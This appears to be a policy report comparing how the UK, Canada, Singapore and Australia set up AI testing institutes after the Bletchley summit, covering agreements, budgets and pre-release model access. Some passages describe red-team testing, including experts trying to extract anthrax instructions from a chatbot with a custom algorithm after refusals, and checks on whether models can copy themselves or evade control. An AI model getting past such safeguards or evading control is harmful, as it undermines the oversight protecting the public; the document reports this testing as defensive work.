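# UK international engagement on AI safety since the Bletchley Park summit, compared with Canada, Singapore and Australia

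## What was agreed at Bletchley Park, and what the four governments wanted

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where about 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society discussed the risks of the most capable AI models. The summit began a British foreign policy, continued after a change of government, of testing AI models, sharing methods with other states and pressing for international agreement on how developers should behave. Canada, Singapore and Australia took part in the summit and have since taken on much of the same work, with different means and priorities.

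### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model from 2023 is unremarkable in 2026. General-purpose models can write text and code, answer scientific questions and attempt tasks that nobody built them for, so their dangers are hard to list in advance. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build nearly all frontier models.

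An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a model can break into a simulated company network, or ask it for help with a dangerous pathogen in many phrasings and count the refusals. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates the model before its release, while the developer can still delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. According to the news report *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, argued at the summit that nobody could ever test complex algorithms exhaustively, so developers must also act quickly when problems appear after release.

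All the Bletchley texts are non-binding. They are public promises, and whoever breaks one risks embarrassment and lost trust but no legal penalty. Under a binding commitment, a state that ratifies a treaty has a legal duty to the other parties to carry it out, and a company that breaks a statute can face a fine or a court order. Binding texts usually use the verb "shall", while the Bletchley texts use "resolve" and "plan to". The non-binding form was a choice, since governments were already negotiating a binding AI treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law at the Council of Europe.

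### What the summit produced

All four governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, China, 22 other countries and the European Union. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories attributed the risks of frontier AI to deliberate misuse and to failures of control, where a model does not act as people intend. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that frontier models may amplify disinformation and that the harm could be catastrophic. They also said developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write risk-based policies at home, which could differ with national circumstances and law.

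The Declaration sets no test that a model must pass and creates no body to check compliance. Its only dated commitment is to meet again in 2024. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called it a statement of intent, and *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (Kinnard, 2023) described the summit's achievements as "arguably modest". The Declaration's value lay mostly in who signed it. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, had invited China against the wishes of some in his own party, and a text that both the US and China would sign was always likely to commit them to little.

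China stayed away on the second day, when a smaller group of ten governments (including these four), the EU and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) discussed testing. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is more cautious. Participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and the governments plan to invest in testing capacity "depending on their circumstances". According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the companies would support appropriate independent evaluation of the next iteration of their models. Neither document specifies how long before release testers would get a model, how deeply they could examine it, or what would happen if they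 found something dangerous.

In the clause of the testing statement that probably matters most to these countries, governments accept a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". In 2023 that mainly meant the United States. A country where people only use the models is still responsible for protecting its citizens, and it may receive test results if the testing government can share them safely. Canada, Singapore and Australia were mostly in this second position. The UK was a partial exception because it already had "privileged access" to the companies' models. Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen that access, and he had just set up a government institute to use it.

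The summit also produced plans for an international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) specified that Bengio's report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Sunak compared the idea to the UN's climate panel.

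Bolder proposals went on a list for later summits. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Others suggested that developers should have to prove that models above certain levels of capability are safe before deploying them, or that governments should test models early in training as well as at the end.

Critics who were not at the summit objected to its focus and to its lack of binding rules. In PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty International complained that the focus on catastrophic risk pushed aside people whom AI already harms, for instance through welfare systems and facial recognition. They also objected that no human rights groups attended, and argued that only binding rules would let injured people seek accountability. The complaint about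 focus is somewhat overstated, since the Declaration mentions bias, privacy and human rights, though in much less detail than frontier risks. The complaint about binding rules is harder to answer. The case for non-binding commitments is that they brought in China and the American companies quickly, and that governments knew too little in 2023 to write good rules. Those are reasons to start with promises, but they weaken each year as governments learn more and still rely on promises.

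A few of the promises were specific enough to check. Bengio's report was due before the next summit, and an interim version appeared in time. Sunak said South Korea and France would host summits in 2024. South Korea did, but France's was delayed until February 2025. The new UK institute was supposed to have its evaluation process ready for the models due out in 2024, which is harder to judge from outside.

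### The common problem

A government can regulate a company on its own territory and set conditions for selling there, but both powers are limited for frontier AI. The developer trains its model abroad under another state's law, and a medium-sized country that imposes demanding conditions alone risks the company launching elsewhere. Even if a country keeps a model out, an attacker abroad can use it to break into a hospital's computers there. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper from the week before the summit, made the general point that AI risks cross national borders.

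Hemmadi (2023), in *Champagne explores Canadian AI safety institute, touts country's role on 'transformative technology'*, asked François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, whether he favoured licences for advanced AI. Champagne would not rule them out, but thought countries would probably have to coordinate them, since no country could insulate itself from the risks.

The four governments have to rely on influence. They can offer developers skilled testers and knowledge of security threats, offer other states methods and staff, and convene meetings. Most of this works only while the developers and other states find it useful. The UK and Canada are partial exceptions. Google DeepMind, one of the leading frontier developers, has its headquarters in London, though an American company owns it. Cohere, a Canadian company, builds its own large language models, though not the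 most capable ones.

### Four starting positions

The UK came to Bletchley with Google DeepMind, a strong research base and close security ties to Washington. It belongs to the G7 group of large industrial democracies and to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was in charge. Sunak did not want to legislate yet. He said a week before the summit that the UK should not be "in a rush to regulate", because it is hard to regulate what one does not fully understand, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. The institute was therefore meant to supply that understanding, and the government told Parliament that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. The UK wanted a shared account of the risks, joint research on evaluation and a continuing series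 of meetings with other countries. It also wanted to lead, as Hemmadi noted at the time.

Canada, also a member of the G7 and the Five Eyes, had more written policy on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023) lists a national AI strategy, which Champagne called the world's first, a voluntary code of conduct from September 2023 and a bill before Parliament, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Canada had also helped launch the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, in 2020. Its AI industry was small relative to its scientific reputation, which rested on researchers such as Bengio. Champagne's ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, was responsible for both promoting and regulating AI, and he spoke of making the country the most attractive place to build it. He told Hemmadi that the UK had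 concentrated on safety and Canada on responsible development, and that the two were complementary. He wanted Canada to help set norms and standards, and was considering an institute like the British one.

Singapore had no frontier developer and does not belong to the Five Eyes or the G7. It is a trading hub where companies use AI models built by others, and it had built ties with both London and Washington. The Ministry of Communications and Information, since renamed the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, led on AI. In September 2023 Singapore had agreed a strategic partnership with the UK that covered international standards for emerging technologies, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In October it had finished comparing its own testing toolkit, AI Verify, with the American government's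 framework for managing AI risk. After the summit, the government told parliament that businesses and citizens have more clarity when countries align their approaches, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *MCI's response to PQ on Government's Approach* (2023). Singapore also wanted to help build the tests. Its media and technology regulator had already partnered with the new UK institute to develop tools for evaluating frontier models, as GovInsider's *The UK's AI Safety Summit takes cutting-edge AI as seriously* reported.

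Australia, another Five Eyes member without a frontier developer, sent Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, and Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, whose department handled AI policy. Husic praised Australian applications of AI, such as hearing implants and bushfire prediction. In the Australian government's *Press conference, AI Safety Summit, London* (2023), he asked for a global framework for testing AI systems before release and for Australia to be heard, and he hoped the results would inform rules at home. His concerns were closer to Amnesty's than to Sunak's. He worried about biased data, jobs and, above all, disinformation, which he feared more than robots taking over. Marles wanted Australia's neighbours to share in the benefits of AI. The government promised to share expertise with the UK institute and put the chief scientist of CSIRO, the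 national research agency, on the panel overseeing Bengio's report, according to the Australian government's *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*. The government did not announce an institute of its own.

### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: The UK hosted the Bletchley summit and launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI).
- May 2024: South Korea hosted the Seoul summit, where Bengio's team presented its interim report.
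- May 2024: Canada and the UK agreed to work together on AI safety research, in the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*.
- May 2024: Singapore designated an existing research centre as its AI safety institute.
- 23 October 2024: New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration.
- 6 November 2024: Singapore and the UK signed a memorandum on AI safety, as Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) records.
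- 12 November 2024: Canada launched its institute, with the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).
- November 2024: The international network of government AI institutes held its first meeting, in San Francisco.
- January 2025: Canada's AI bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, where, according to the UK government, Bengio's team presented its full report.
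- February 2025: The UK renamed AISI the AI Security Institute.
- November 2025: Australia announced an AI safety institute.
- December 2025: The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
- February 2026: India hosted the next summit in the series, in New Delhi.
- 21 September 2026: Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control, a leaders' appeal for oversight of frontier AI; the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists Australia, Canada and Singapore among the first signatories, but not the UK.
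- 22 September 2026: Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham, the UK prime minister, would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker an AI agreement.
- 9 November 2026: Canada and Cohere signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris; the other three governments are not on the first list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).
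- 30 November 2026: Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the G20 and offered AISI's expertise to other countries, in the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).
- 2 December 2026: Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the UK would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law.

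## Setting up a national testing institute

In early 2023 hardly any government employed people who could test a frontier model. National AI institutes are meant to close that gap. Their staff test models, or pay others to study them, and explain the results to ministers. Canada, Singapore and Australia followed the UK with much smaller bodies, and none copied the British design.

### Choices in the design

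The choice of host organisation affects most of a testing institute's later work. A team inside a ministry is close to decision-makers and can work with intelligence agencies on pathogens and cyberattacks, where much of the useful knowledge is secret. But it is limited to civil service pay, and a new prime minister can move it to another department within days. A university can hire researchers more easily and let them publish their findings, but few academics hold security clearances and ministers have less reason to listen to them. A research council already knows how to pick good projects and has links to laboratories across the country, but its grants run for years, and a developer preparing a release may want an answer within weeks.

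A national institute can test models itself, fund research or act as a coordinator. Testing costs the most. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at AISI trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the system refused they used a custom algorithm. Work like this takes engineers who know how safeguards fail, specialists who can tell a dangerous answer from nonsense, a lot of computing power and a developer willing to allow the tests. Funding research costs less and draws in people who would never join the civil service, but ministers can't rely on it to find out whether the latest model is dangerous. Coordination is the cheapest option. A few officials can follow the research, advise regulators and represent the country abroad, but they depend on others to run the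 tests.

Governments also have to decide which harms a testing institute should cover. AI safety in the broad sense covers any serious harm from AI, including biased decisions, bad medical advice and loss of privacy. AI security is narrower and concerns attackers and criminals who might use a model for hacking or weapons, though governments usually also include models that escape human control. A small team can become very good at a few hard tests if its scope is narrow. Broadening the scope would cover harms that far more people already experience, but the team might then do none of its work well.

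None of the four institutes can force a developer to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation would change this. A body without such powers can start work at once, and developers may speak more openly to testers who cannot fine them. But a company can stop cooperating whenever it likes, or whenever its own government presses it to, as the White House briefly did in September 2026.

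### The UK: a team of testers inside government

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak's government announced in April 2023 under its original name, the Foundation Model Taskforce. It had £100 million and was modelled on the team that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and recruited researchers from companies and universities. At Bletchley Park the government made the taskforce a permanent institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair.

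The design of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on hiring people who could earn more elsewhere. The institute calls itself a startup in government, and its senior staff have come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. An early description on its website counted just over 30 technical staff. By July 2026 there were more than 100, according to the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this recruitment among AISI's main achievements, given the lower salaries. But a team that relies on a few dozen sought-after specialists can shrink quickly. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons but remains at the institute as vice-chair,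 according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

AISI tests models before and after release. Its researchers examine how much a model can help with cyberattacks, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it can copy itself or evade attempts to control it. They also work on remedies, including alignment (getting a model to behave reliably as people intend) and control (overseeing a model that may not). By DSIT's count, they had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the time of its 2026 report. The tests' findings are a better measure of this work than the number of models tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which developers could then fix before release.

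AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's researchers found that AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry, and that the length of some cyber tasks the systems could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI later compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anybody can download and run. On cyber tasks, recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This gap limits what testing before release can achieve, because a safeguard on a closed model protects only until open models catch up. AISI also gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, which several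 other national institutes use.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The aim was to focus on national security risks and crime prevention, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice from ADS, the trade body for the aerospace, defence and security industries. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute's remit would no longer include bias or freedom of speech.

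When the government introduced the institute in 2023, it listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the effects on society that testers would examine. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, objected that the government was now leaving alone a range of harms it had promised to tackle. A model that sorts job applications or benefit claims can treat thousands of people unfairly even if no one attacks it, and a security institute has no particular reason to test for that kind of harm.

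Kyle replied that the institute's work would not change and that the new name was the logical next step. Hogarth said that the focus had been on security from the start. They were right about much of the research. AISI still studies alignment and control, which are safety problems, as well as how AI influences people and how society can cope with its spread. Its researchers have since published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. But the claim that nothing changed is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan. A team of this size has to leave things out, and it is reasonable to put biological weapons first. The government gave a weaker answer on who would do the testing that AISI had dropped. Equality and data protection regulators can act against a company that uses a biased system, but they do not examine frontier models before release.

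The name change was also politically useful, though ministers did not describe it that way. Governments of any party will fund security, and four months later the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. The new name probably helped AISI, which has kept its staff and most of its budget under three prime ministers.

### The 2026 move and the new money

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places it in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside an AI Taskforce that runs the overall AI strategy. The rest of DSIT's work went to other departments, including those for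 business and culture.

Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the wider reorganisation had scattered responsibility for technology across government and that experts were divided over it. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, argued that DSIT had only just recovered from its own creation and that another round of moves would take up time and distract it. AISI, which had an unusual degree of influence with Burnham, arguably had the most to gain. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies had persuaded him that AI might soon develop with little human involvement. He also had AISI publish its letter briefing him on the risks. The drawback is that AISI now shares an office with a taskforce whose job is to spread AI through the public services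 and the economy.

DSIT (2025) planned to cut AISI's budget by 9 per cent before inflation, from £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 to £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. It described the lower sum as enough to maintain current operations. The October 2026 Budget reversed the cut by giving AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This would increase the £240 million already planned for those four years by half, although the Treasury did not specify the period the new money covers.

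Several larger figures reported around the same time include money for bodies other than AISI. The same announcement listed £165 million for protection against biological threats, most of it for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, and £130 million for two cyber defence programmes. The UK Prime Minister's Office later cited £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's share of that would be just under a quarter. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported a total of more than £700 million, which also includes support for British technology firms.

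### Canada: a small office and two research streams

Canada launched its institute on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and designed it around the AI researchers in its universities. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, contrasted this with the British and American institutes, which their governments had set up partly to test models that developers submitted voluntarily.

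Three organisations share the work. A dedicated office inside Champagne's industry ministry oversees the research agenda and deals with other countries. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which already ran the national AI strategy, funds research that scientists propose themselves. The National Research Council, the federal government's own research organisation, carries out projects the government requests, in areas such as cybersecurity, and projects involving institutes abroad. CIFAR receives C$27 million, according to its announcement of the programme, so a little over half the original budget goes to outside researchers. The ministry's office and the National Research Council share the remaining C$23 million over five years.

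Splitting the choice of research between academics and officials is sensible because academics choose questions that officials would not think of, and officials can still order work on a problem they have this year. According to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), CIFAR took Bengio's international report as its first guide to priorities, with a council of researchers and representatives of the partner organisations to steer the programme.

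Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister to use in Parliament, lists the institute's results from its first year or so. CIFAR had funded ten short, high-risk projects on topics such as misinformation and trustworthy models. It had also started two longer projects, on fake evidence in the courts and on AI models that handle minority dialects badly. The National Research Council had begun 13 projects, including some on deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous AI agents. The institute had funded alignment research with AISI and signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere.

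This is a much broader idea of safety than the British one. Canada took on dialect bias nine months after AISI gave up similar work in February 2025. But if a developer released a dangerous model tomorrow, the Canadian government could not quickly learn much about it from thirteen research projects and a set of university grants, and ministers would probably ring London or Washington. The government seems to have noticed this weakness, and in October 2026 it agreed with the UK to share more information about frontier models and to explore exchanging staff, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

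The two governments sometimes mean the same thing by "safety" and "security". The Canadian institute's French name uses *sécurité*, which covers both, and Champagne called it an institute for "Artificial Intelligence Security" in the English launch announcement.

The national AI strategy of June 2026 included C$50 million for the institute, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026). The article gives no period for the funding, which could add to the 2024 budget or partly restate it.

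### Singapore: a university centre and an active regulator

In May 2024 Singapore made an existing laboratory its national AI safety institute rather than building a new one. It chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had opened in 2022 with S$50 million of public money. The centre worked on technology that lets people share data and use digital systems without having to take their safety on trust. As the national institute, it covers model testing, safer model design, methods for telling whether content is genuine, and governance. Using the existing laboratory and its researchers saved a year or two of recruitment.

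A university centre cannot make policy or speak for the state, so Singapore leaves both to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA regulates telecommunications and media, but it is also supposed to help the digital industry grow. It helped to fund the Digital Trust Centre, develops testing tools such as AI Verify, writes guidance for companies and handles much of the work with other governments. A foreign official who wants to discuss AI testing with Singapore needs to talk to the centre about the science and to IMDA about nearly everything else.

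IMDA focuses mainly on testing AI as companies in Singapore use it. A bank that builds a customer service chatbot on someone else's model needs to know whether the finished product invents answers or leaks personal data, and a test of the underlying model in London will not show that. IMDA's other priority is language. Singapore has several official languages and its neighbours have dozens more, so safeguards that developers have tuned mainly in English may fail there first. In late 2024 IMDA brought together testers from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four language models, in English and in their own languages. It published the results in February 2025, in the same week that the British government took bias out of AISI's remit.

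The arrangement suits a small state that wants useful tests soon. It is less suited to secret work on weapons, which a university is badly placed to do. It also gives IMDA two roles that can conflict, because an authority that promotes AI adoption has some reason to prefer reassuring tests.

### Australia: a late start

Australia was already a member of the Network, the group of government AI institutes, a year before it announced its own institute. In the meantime, officials and government scientists did Australia's work for the Network, and Australia and Canada jointly led a research track on AI-generated content. This arrangement cost little, but it left Australia without a team whose main job was to evaluate models.

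The Australian government announced its institute in November 2025, as part of the department responsible for industry and science, and planned to open it in early 2026. The National AI Plan, published a week later, gave it A$29.9 million. Its task is to monitor and test AI systems, share what it learns, and help existing regulators respond. Its mandate covers both model capabilities and the harm people suffer from AI in use. This is wider than AISI's mandate and closer to what Husic had asked for at Bletchley.

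On 25 May 2026 the institute was still "currently being established", according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The main reason is that Australia began two years after the UK. After Bletchley the Australian government worked on voluntary guidance and a proposal for mandatory rules, and it turned to an institute as it moved away from the mandatory rules. Six months is also a short time to hire technical staff when AISI and the companies are looking for the same people.

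The Australian institute's clearest public tasks so far come from the memorandum with the UK. The two institutes aim to share information on new capabilities and good testing practice, do joint research on measuring and managing risks, and support the Network. The Australian government also expects this work to build technical skill at home. For now, Australia is mostly learning from other countries' tests, which is probably the right way for a latecomer to start, since AISI's methods and software are available and copying them is much cheaper than developing new ones.

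### What each country spends

The four budgets are in four currencies and cover different periods, so comparing them requires currency conversion and a few assumptions. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted AISI's new £120 million into US$161 million in October 2026, a rate of about US$1.34 to the pound. McLauchlan's article implies a rate of C$1.25 to the US dollar. For the other two currencies, approximate rates of S$1.30 and A$1.50 to the US dollar are accurate enough for this comparison.

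- **UK:** DSIT planned £60 million for 2026/27, before the new Budget money.
- **Canada:** C$50 million over five years is C$10 million a year. That is US$8 million, or about £6 million.
- **Singapore:** If the S$50 million from 2022 also covers five years, it comes to S$10 million a year, again about £6 million.
- **Australia:** Spread over four years, the usual period in an Australian budget, A$29.9 million is about A$7.5 million a year, or a little under £4 million.

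AISI therefore has roughly ten times the yearly budget of the Canadian or Singapore institute. The 2026 announcements would narrow the gap slightly under generous assumptions. If AISI's £120 million covers the same four years as its existing plan, it would have £90 million a year. If Canada's second C$50 million is all new and lasts five years, the Canadian institute would have about £12 million a year, and AISI's budget would be between seven and eight times as large.

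For testing, total spending matters more than spending per resident, because a test of a frontier model costs the same in a small country as in a large one. Singapore spends the most per resident, at about 95p, followed by the UK at about 87p on its original plan. Canada and Australia each spend less than 15p.

The UK figure leaves out AISI's priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. At commercial prices, the time on them could add a lot to its real budget. Canada's total leaves out staff and laboratories that the National Research Council and the universities already had. Singapore's figure overstates its spending by including a centre that also does research unrelated to frontier AI, but understates it by excluding what IMDA spends on testing from its own budget. All four figures are plans, and DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and may differ from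 what it finally spends. None of the budgets includes early access to models, which is the most valuable thing AISI receives and for which no government pays a market price.

### The four designs compared

| | UK | Canada | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2023, from a taskforce | November 2024 | May 2024, from a centre opened in 2022 | Announced November 2025 |
| Host | Cabinet Office, previously DSIT | Industry ministry, with the National Research Council and CIFAR | Nanyang Technological University, with IMDA | Industry and science department |
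| Main work | Testing frontier models, research on safeguards | Funding and commissioning research | Research, with testing tools and guidance from IMDA | Monitoring, testing and advice to regulators, as planned |
| Scope | Security and loss of control | Broad safety | Broad safety, with attention to languages and applications | Broad safety |
| Power to demand models | No | No | No | No |
| Yearly budget, approximate | £60 million, plus a share of £120 million | £6 million, perhaps more from 2026 | £6 million | Under £4 million |
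| People | More than 100 technical staff | A ministry office, council scientists and funded academics | University researchers and IMDA officials | A new departmental team |
| State in 2026 | Established and growing | Working, mainly through research projects | Working, with duties split between two bodies | Still being set up in May |

Copying AISI would be a poor use of money for most other countries, although their governments treat the British design as the one to follow and The Star called it a model for countries that face the same risks. A second full testing team would need the same scarce specialists and the same access to American companies, and would largely repeat AISI's results. Canada's and Singapore's institutes add more by working on dialects, courtrooms and finished applications, which AISI mostly ignores. The argument for a larger team at home is that a country relying on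 AISI could lose access to its results. AISI may not be free to share what a developer told it in confidence, and a future British government could lose interest. A country probably needs enough testers of its own to understand a foreign result and check part of it, perhaps twenty people rather than a hundred.

AISI may have to broaden its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its privileged access is no longer secure, and they want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers and take on neglected research, such as how to identify and trace AI agents. They also warn against overstretching its staff and turning it into a research funder, though it already funds research, with more than £15 million in grants.

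Outsiders can judge each institute by whether it has its own budget line and technical staff, publishes methods that others can repeat, and has run tests that led developers to fix something, rather than relying on its announcements. AISI meets all these criteria, although the public cannot verify many of the fixes because publishing the details would help attackers. The Canadian institute has a budget and a list of named projects, and its first five years of funding run until about 2029, so for now it can fairly be judged on whether officials use its research. Singapore's results are harder to credit to its institute because IMDA does so much of the visible work. For Australia, the first thing to look for is an evaluation designed and run by the institute's own staff.

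Independence is harder to check. All four institutes belong to, or work beside, a part of government that also promotes AI, and no law protects their right to publish unwelcome findings. A minister who has just announced a large investment by an AI company may not welcome a finding that the company's new model helps people make weapons. AISI's move to the centre of government makes the prime minister more likely to read such a finding, but also gives the prime minister's office more say over whether it is shared more widely.

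## Getting access to AI models before release

Early access to models is the feature of AISI that other governments find hardest to copy. Developers grant this access voluntarily and can withhold it for any particular model.

### How an institute obtains a model

The institute and the developer first agree on who may use the model, which risks the testers will examine, how they will protect the developer's secrets and who will see the results. A memorandum of understanding can cover the general terms, leaving the two sides to settle the details for each release.

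The developer then decides what access to give testers. The least it can offer is the public interface, the same chat window or software connection that customers will use. Testers can use it to check whether the safeguards hold, but when the model refuses a request, they do not learn what it could have done. To measure that, they need a version with the safeguards switched off or loosened. Anthropic released one model in both forms in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. A tester who has only Fable can check the safeguards but cannot properly measure the model's ability to do the blocked tasks.

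A developer can also share internal information, such as the model's written reasoning, the results of the company's own tests or an explanation of how the safeguards work. This saves testers from spending their few days on weaknesses the company already knows about.

Pre-release access often lasts only a few days. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI published its safety document for the model on 17 November. Four days is long enough to run many existing tests at once, but AISI had needed five months to build the main test it used. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, typically took 42.6 hours to complete the same test, so a single run would have taken almost half of the four days.

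The testers report their findings to the developer, who can strengthen the safeguards, restrict access to the model or delay its release, but AISI cannot veto a release. OpenAI, for example, retests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards) found in earlier rounds of testing. After AISI's November test, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how much AISI's test influenced these changes, because OpenAI had also run its own tests.

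Publication is usually the last step, and AISI published its Astra results on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. Developers have good reason to want trade secrets left out, as institutes do with anything that would help an attacker. But a company that can end the arrangement at any time has some influence over whether unfavourable results are published, even if the agreement gives it none. The December results are mildly reassuring on this point, because AISI published alarming findings and also disclosed a mistake in its own set-up.

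### From Bletchley to signed agreements

At Bletchley, Sunak argued for outside testing on the grounds that companies should not "mark their own homework", as Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quoted him. According to the UK government, the governments there also hoped to share evaluation results with other countries "where relevant". This sharing probably mattered more to Canada, Singapore and Australia than having their own access to models before release.

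Even the UK was slow to get access. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet given AISI access. When Computer Weekly asked DSIT about this for its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, DSIT replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

DSIT was referring to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and others joined later. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Canada's Cohere and China's Zhipu.ai among the first sixteen. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists three outcomes the companies should achieve: identifying and managing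 the risks of their models, holding themselves accountable for doing so, and being open about their approach. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it measures severe risks, and to hold back a model if it could not reduce those risks enough.

These promises help a testing institute only indirectly. Under the text, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the possible evaluators include their home governments, which for most of the leading developers means the US government. AISI gained no right of access to any company's model, but it did gain standards to test models against. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and an outside tester can check whether OpenAI has applied it correctly.

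In practice, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models through agreements with individual companies. The British government signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. By April 2026 AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI tells job applicants that it has "priority access to top models". It has also expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum. A British law would have the most force over Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

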